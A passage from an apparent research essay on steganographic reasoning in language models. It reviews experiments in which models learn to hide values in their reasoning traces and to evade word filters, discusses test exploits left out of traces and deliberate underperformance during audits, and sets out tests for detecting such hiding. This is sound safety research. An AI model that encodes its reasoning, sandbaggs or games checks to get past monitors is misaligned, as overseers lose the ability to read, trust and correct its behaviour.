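Steganographic reasoning reached 95 percent accuracy in six of eleven combinations of model and task, but it needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as messaging. In the other five, it hadn't reached that level when the researchers stopped training, after two to about ten times as many steps as messaging needed. One of these five involved the largest model, which got only twice as many steps as it had needed for messaging.

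So exploration is only part of the difficulty. Schulz and colleagues suggest the rest comes from how much the network must do at once. As it produces a token, it has to read its last hidden value, update it, encode the new one and continue a sensible answer to an unrelated question. Each of the simpler skills requires only part of this work. They didn't test this hypothesis.

Qwen's training shows that early failures can be misleading. The model needed 10,200 steps to reach 95 percent accuracy on individual values. It got no complete nine-value sequence right until step 4,300 and fewer than a tenth right until around step 9,500, but within about 900 more steps it got over 90 percent right. A developer who counted only complete sequences and stopped at step 9,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

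### The exception

Models learned steganographic reasoning under all three methods on one task, a packing puzzle in which the model tries many combinations of items and reports the best. The choice of which combinations to try is meant to be arbitrary, so the model can use it to encode information without making its answer worse.

Schulz and colleagues prompted nine models to use encoded reasoning, and only GPT-5.5 succeeded. It tracked a hidden value through 24 updates and gave the right final answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer immediately. When a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each hidden value, its accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent in about twenty steps, and its text became less suspicious as it learned.

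A developer wouldn't reward a model for hiding its work, so the researchers also ran a version without a reward for each hidden value. It rewarded only the final answer and penalized suspicious text. The same Qwen model stayed near chance for all 40 steps. A much larger one, with 397 billion parameters, reached 100 percent accuracy on the final answer by step 30. It also learned to record all nine intermediate values correctly, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so.

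Schulz and colleagues tested whether the models used what they had written by changing one recorded value and letting the model continue. In the two successful reinforcement learning runs on this task, the error carried forward into 84 and 71 percent of the later values, so the models largely relied on the hidden trace.

This outcome-only run has the same form as the ten-step example above, with nine hidden values and an answer. If the reference made each choice at random, the finished code would add 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. Ignoring the deduction for suspicious text, the code would have lowered the reward net of the KL penalty if β were above about 0.07. At β = 0.02, the finished code would still have raised the net reward, but a half-learned one would not have. The run had no KL penalty, so nobody knows whether one would have prevented the model from learning the code.

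The larger model's prompt described the code, so the model only had to learn that using it was worthwhile. Its text was fairly conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2 out of 10, though the score was still falling when training stopped.

### Codes that models learned despite a penalty

Skaf and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty, rewarding right answers but deducting reward whenever the reasoning trace contained certain strings. The models had to invent their own substitutes for those strings. In one task, Qwen2.5-3B had to track which side of a coin was up through a series of flips, and lost reward for writing "heads", "tails" or their initials. In successful runs, it used other letters instead.

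The model's answers depended on these letters. When the researchers started the trace with a fixed letter, regardless of the coin's actual state, accuracy fell from 98 percent to about 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Starting the trace without a letter did not affect accuracy.

The KL coefficient, β, was only 0.001. If the reference model gives each new letter a probability of one in 10,000, six of them add 55 nats to the divergence, and the penalty, summed over the response, is 0.055. Avoiding six forbidden strings raised the reward by up to 0.36 under the paper's formula, so the penalty was far too weak to prevent the substitution. With a β of 0.02, the penalty would exceed that gain, at 1.1, if every new letter remained that improbable. But if the reference model predicted the pattern after the first letter and gave each further one a probability of one half, the divergence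 would be only 12.7 nats. The penalty would then be 0.25, and the substitution would still increase the net reward.

Even with such a weak penalty, the model found a substitute in only one of three final runs. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a longer account of the same experiments, reports that the researchers helped the model by letting it learn the task before they penalised any words, introducing the forbidden strings in stages, and adding a bonus to keep its choice of tokens varied. Some runs still got stuck at a point where replacing a single letter would have raised the reward.

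But when the prompt suggested a pair of substitute words, the model quickly and reliably learned to use them. It also learned faster when the researchers mixed in ready-made solutions, which made up as much as a tenth of each training batch. Both results suggest that the main obstacle was finding the substitution rather than using it.

It's debatable how well any of this was hidden. A commenter on the post pointed out that two of the letters, S and D, may have stood for "same" and "different". On multiplication problems, also with a coefficient of 0.001, the model replaced forbidden words and signs with synonyms and then with a similar-looking symbol. On a logic task, it misspelled a forbidden word. A word filter missed these traces, but a person could follow most of them easily. They show that a model will switch to another way of writing something it needs, and that it uses familiar ways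 first.

In a third experiment, Skaf and colleagues used a stronger KL term. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about what characters in a story believe, and penalised it for writing certain characters' names. The KL coefficient started at 0.2 and was adjusted automatically to bring the divergence towards a target. The model still began to use initials, nicknames and other stand-ins, even for names it had never seen in training. Its scores dipped when it first stopped writing names and recovered as the stand-ins appeared, which suggests that it relied on the stand-ins.

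The trainer also gave the model a small bonus of 0.022 for every token, because the reasoning had tended to collapse without it. Skaf and colleagues note that a KL penalty favours shorter traces, since each additional token can add to the total. The bonus countered that preference but didn't reduce the penalty for choosing an unlikely word. So this is the best evidence here that substitutes can emerge under a non-negligible KL term. Still, most of the substitutes were the kind of shorthand that people use, and they may have been fairly likely under the reference model.

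*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to get a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce reasoning that was both useful and unreadable. Training rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems and for writing traces that another model rated as illegible. With a weak rater, the model earned both rewards by putting a long stretch of nonsense before an ordinary readable solution. With a stronger rater, it wrote useless nonsense. In about 4,000 steps and a billion generated tokens, it never came close to the accuracy of even very short runs with readable reasoning.

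That post doesn't give a KL coefficient, so it isn't clear whether a penalty contributed to the failure. The prompt permitted strange reasoning and strangeness increased the reward, so the model had an incentive to depart from the reference. The model's small size is a more likely explanation. One commenter guessed that it was 10 to 1,000 times too small.

### How much of the credit belongs to the penalty?

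None of these experiments compares runs that differ only in their KL penalty, so they can't show how much protection the penalty adds. They do show that steganographic reasoning is hard to learn without one. Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed it in a production model, and Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. If steganographic reasoning is rare with or without a penalty, the penalty probably isn't the main reason it is rare.

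The results are reassuring about present models writing ordinary text. Schulz and colleagues deliberately made the task easy, with short calculations, codes described in advance and, in most runs, a reward for every hidden value. To conceal a real plan, a model would have to track far more than a running total. If models fail under these conditions, they are unlikely to learn the same ability by accident.

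There are two reasons not to extend that conclusion very far. First, the researchers applied reinforcement learning only to small and medium-sized models and tested the most capable ones only by prompting, the weakest method. On the packing puzzle, more capable models succeeded where others failed, both under prompting and with the outcome-only reward. Large developers also train with far more samples, which helps most when the obstacle is finding a rare behaviour. Second, the codes in the study may have been unusually hard to learn, although letting the model design its own didn't help.

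The packing puzzle resembles ordinary work in that both involve arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents are full of them, such as the names of variables in a program. When a choice doesn't affect the quality of the work, a model can use it to encode information without also having to make it serve the task. The reference model is also likely to give several options similar probabilities, so hiding a bit there adds the least to the KL divergence. The difficulty of learning a code and the penalty for using it are therefore not independent safeguards, because both are weakest for these arbitrary choices.

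## What would have to be measured instead?

Legibility depends on the reader and on how the model uses the trace, so measuring it requires a reader other than the model and a task on which the trace makes a difference. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI likewise treat monitoring as depending both on how informative a model's output is and on how much a given monitor can extract from it.

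### The gap between two readers

Anwar and colleagues compare how much usable information (the gain in a reader's best score on a chosen task) a text holds for two readers. The *receiver* can decode whatever the text hides, and the *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. For a reasoning trace, the receiver is the model that wrote it. The steganographic gap is

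gap = receiver's gain from the trace − sentinel's gain from the trace

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1. When positive, this is the share of the trace's value to the receiver that the sentinel can't get.

As an invented example, suppose both models solve 40 percent of a set of problems without the trace. With the trace, the receiver solves 90 percent and the sentinel 50 percent. The receiver gains 50 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 40 points, or 0.8 when normalised.

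The restaurant bill example shows how this measure differs from a KL divergence. Suppose the policy and the reference each answer 44 in 5 percent of cases when they have no trace. After a trace that ends in 40, the policy always answers 44 and the reference does so in 10 percent of cases. With the reference as sentinel, the policy gains 95 points from the trace and the sentinel gains 5, so the gap is 90 points, although the change added only 2.3 nats to the divergence. The policy that answered in clear German had a divergence of 25 nats, but a sentinel that can read German would gain as much from the text as the policy does, so the gap would be zero.

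### What the experiments found

Current models are poor at steganographic reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues simulated it. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote traces for mathematics, science and coin-tracking problems. They scrambled a growing share of the words before showing the traces to a sentinel. When the sentinel was an identical model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 for plain text to 1 for fully scrambled text. When the sentinel was a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was negative at low levels of scrambling, because the weaker model had more to gain from the traces.

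In another experiment, three models were trained to track a coin through a series of flips. One wrote plainly, one used two code words for heads and tails, and one used four.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.01 |
| Two code words | Plain | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Four code words | Plain | 0.92 |

The sentinels in the middle two rows each faced two words they hadn't learned, but their gaps were 0.70 and 0.29, so counting the unfamiliar words in a trace would have been a poor substitute for testing the sentinel that reads it. When the researchers made an untrained sentinel reason for longer about traces with two code words, the gap shrank and the sentinel worked out their meanings more often.

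The result also depends on the task. On the mathematics and science problems, scrambling all the words but leaving the digits alone produced a gap of at most 0.15, because the sentinel could still find the answer among the numbers. The same kind of trace produced a large gap when the task was to say whether the text mentioned being evaluated, because that information was only in the words.

In another test, a model summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its summary. It learned to signal the decision through a positive or negative tone. The model and an untrained sentinel then each predicted about 88 percent of decisions correctly, so there was no positive gap between them. The model had encoded the decision in a way that any capable reader could pick up.

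### Classical secrecy as a special case

Anwar and colleagues prove that their measure includes the older theory of hidden messages. Suppose half of a batch of texts carry a message and the task is to say which ones. The receiver knows this for every text, so seeing a text raises its accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. The sentinel may use any statistical test. Its best accuracy is ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The receiver gains ½ and the sentinel ½TV, so

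normalised gap = 1 − TV ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

where D is the KL divergence between texts with and without a message, and the inequality is Pinsker's again. At 0.1 nats, the gap is at least 0.78. If a code exists, then, a small divergence guarantees a large gap on this task.

Performance on another task may expose even a perfectly secure code. For example, if the hidden message helps the receiver pass difficult software tests, the receiver will pass more of them than the sentinel does with the same text.

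### What a zero gap leaves open

Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, a text can have no gap on any of them and a positive gap on some other task. The hidden content in such a text must be useless for every task on the list, so each added task narrows what can go undetected. They also prove that the gap can be zero during an audit and positive later if the receiver needs another fact to use the hidden content and the audit omits that fact. The missing fact might be as subtle as whether the model believes it is under evaluation.

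A positive gap doesn't prove that the text contains a code. In one example from the paper, a text contains a noisy but open clue. A competent receiver answers correctly 69 percent of the time, while a sentinel too weak to use the clue stays at 50 percent. The researchers therefore suggest trying several sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the capable ones.

Choosing a test task is easier for encoded reasoning than for hidden messages in general. The model needs the encoded content to solve the original problem, so that problem is an obvious choice. But if the trace openly states its answer at the end, both readers can copy it, and the gap between them is zero however obscure the steps were. To avoid this, a tester can cut the trace off before the answer appears. Content that serves a second purpose, such as a plan to insert a flaw in a program, needs a separate task.

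The definition also uses each reader's best possible score, which prompting may understate. For example, a model that recognised the audit could do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be harder than in an ordinary test, because ignoring the trace altogether would look suspicious and the model would have to match the performance of a sentinel it might not know.

The measure can miss unfaithful reasoning completely. In the UK AISI experiments, many traces omitted the exploit that the code then used. Such a trace helps neither reader name the exploit, so the gap on that task is zero.

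Guan and colleagues' tests are better suited to that failure. They give a monitor the trace and check whether it can identify something about the model's behaviour that the testers already know. In one test, the coding task is impossible, so a program that passes must have cheated. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that caught 30 percent of cheating and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest work would score about 0.30, and random guessing scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't materially lower these scores at the frontier scale of the time. When they deliberately put reward pressure on the traces, their tests detected the damage.

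### Can a weaker model follow the trace?

A trace may be clear to a monitor as capable as the model that wrote it but too compressed for a less capable one. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models, covering competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. Two small models received partial traces, as the readers in Sullivan and Koller's study did, but the small models also saw the problem and could continue the reasoning. The main score was their average accuracy across all the cut-off points, on problems that all the large models had solved.

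GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81 percent, but ranked eleventh for how much its traces helped the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, with an accuracy of 70 percent, ranked first. Traces from more accurate models tended to help somewhat less (a rank correlation of −0.39), and longer traces tended to help more (0.68). The rankings were similar for both small models.

The score was also somewhat useful for monitoring. When small models judged whether mathematics traces were correct, they raised fewer false alarms about models with high scores. For errors the researchers had planted, the rank correlation between the score and the share of the small models' objections that were justified was 0.90. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for trace length, perhaps because the small models lacked the facts to check the reasoning.

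This test can detect when a model leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs. Such omissions may add very little to the KL divergence if the reference model sometimes makes them too. But a low score could mean that the trace is encoded, that it is terse, or that the reader doesn't understand the subject. A high score doesn't establish that the model used the trace to reach its answer, since a model can write a clear derivation after settling on an answer by other means. The researchers also didn't test human readers.

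### Does performance survive rewording?

A model could hide a value in its choice between two phrasings. To test for this, researchers can have a second model reword the trace, then check whether the first model still reaches its original answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure how rewording changes the probability of that answer. Their score is zero if the probability stays the same and approaches −1 if the answer becomes very unlikely. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gives −0.84.

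They combine this with two other tests, in which they remove the trace or replace it with one from an unrelated problem. The table shows what they expect to happen to the original answer's probability.

| How the model reaches its answer | Trace removed | Trace reworded | Trace replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning in the trace | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Reasoning encoded in the wording | Falls | Falls | Falls |
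| Internal reasoning while writing the trace | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Answer settled before the trace | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

Liu and colleagues checked this on 7-billion-parameter Olmo models fine-tuned to show each fault. On three kinds of puzzle, the test for each fault distinguished the faulty model from a healthy one. But for encoded reasoning, the signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later.

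Rewording can detect a code in the phrasing even if the code added only a few nats of KL. It is much less useful when the hidden content lies in what the text says. In the restaurant bill example, a faithful rewording keeps the total of 40, the policy still answers 44, and the trace passes the test.

Anwar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using loan summaries. They trained models on six simple codes for an applicant's nationality, two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. Each model's decisions were 100 percent accurate on the original summaries. The table gives each model's accuracy after another model reworded the summaries under mild or more aggressive instructions.

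| Location of the code | After mild rewording | After aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The aggressive rewording disrupted the codes in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of 16 percent of the summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same figure, a twelvefold error. In the original summaries, the steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points.

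A drop in performance after rewording is therefore ambiguous. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), a study of how to reduce the cost of long reasoning, reworded earlier reasoning at roughly the same length, and successes fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69. The study didn't test for codes, and lost or altered details could have caused the drop without one.

The same ambiguity affects a test that Anthropic has used. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic fine-tunes one copy of the base model on a reasoning model's original traces and another on reworded ones, then compares their performance. If the two do equally well, the original traces may have contained no code, the code may have survived the rewording, or the copies may have failed to learn it.

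### Does changing a value change the answer?

A tester can also edit one number in the trace and let the model continue. Suppose the restaurant trace now ends in 50 instead of 40. A model that takes the number as the total will answer 50, and one that silently adds the service charge will answer 55. A model that still answers 44 probably didn't rely on that number. The test is therefore a good way to find out how a model uses a word or figure whose ordinary meaning has shifted.

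Schulz and colleagues used such edits to confirm that their models relied on the hidden values the models had written. Liu and colleagues cite work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who found that modifying an ordinary trace changed the final answer in some cases but not in others.

An edit tests only the part of the trace that the tester changed. If the hidden value is encoded in the phrasing, changing the visible numbers won't alter it. An unchanged answer can also mean that the model corrected the error by recalculating from the question, or that the trace contained the same value elsewhere.

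The edited trace may also be one that the model would almost never write, and the model may behave differently than usual when given it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes a way to check whether models notice such edits, using traces with steps removed or an irrelevant step added. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern that removing or replacing traces may disturb some model families more than others for reasons unrelated to encoding.

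### When the measurement becomes a reward

A developer who can measure legibility may want to reward it. Existing reward models don't seem to do this. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* found almost no relationship between the scores three reward models gave to traces and how much those traces helped weaker readers, once the comparison was limited to problems that every model had solved.

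A small gap can be a poor target on its own. In the worked example, the receiver gained 50 points from the trace and the sentinel gained 10. Training might close that gap by making the trace clearer, so that the sentinel's gain rises to 50. But it might also close the gap by teaching the model to do most of its reasoning internally, so that the receiver's gain falls to 10 and the trace is no easier to read.

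Anwar and colleagues avoided the second outcome when they used the gap as a reward. They trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model to reword the four-code-word traces, rewarding a small gap and penalising any rewording that changed the receiver's answer. The rewording nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the traces more useful to the sentinel. They suggest training reasoning models themselves this way in future, but acknowledge that someone could use the same measure to train a model to be harder to monitor.

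Rewording can also discourage a policy from encoding its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers having a fixed model rewrite the trace during training before the policy continues from it. If the policy drifts into language that the fixed model can't understand, the rewrite loses content and the policy earns less reward. The policy might still learn a code that survives this particular rewriter, so the paper proposes training with one rewriter and deploying with a very different one.

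The same precaution makes sense for the other tests, because it avoids the problem UK AISI had when it used the same model to reward and measure faithfulness. A developer could keep some readers, tasks and kinds of edit out of training and use them only for evaluation. If legibility improved for the training readers but not for the reserved ones, the policy would probably have learned to satisfy the training readers in particular. Even reserved tests lose some independence if the developer keeps choosing the training run that does best on them.

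### The KL divergence as an inexpensive alarm

These tests need suitable tasks with known answers, and they take much more computation than a KL estimate. To measure the gap, Anwar and colleagues usually sampled five traces per question and ten answers per trace. With two readers, that is 100 answers per question, plus the answers sampled without a trace. A trainer that uses a KL penalty already has the probabilities needed for a KL estimate.

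Anwar and colleagues suggest screening first with statistical methods that take little compute, then using their own test where a closer look is necessary. The KL divergence is suitable for the initial screening when the concern is gross drift. A sudden rise in the total divergence per response on some group of prompts may mean that the policy has started to write garbled text, repeat itself or switch languages, and reading a few traces will often show which. It is sensible to start reading at the positions where the divergence is highest.

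Developers shouldn't rely on the alarm alone to choose which traces get the more demanding tests. If they tested only the traces with the highest divergence, the whole sample could consist of traces that diverge because of harmless stylistic habits. Testing a random selection as well would give low-divergence traces a chance of being inspected.
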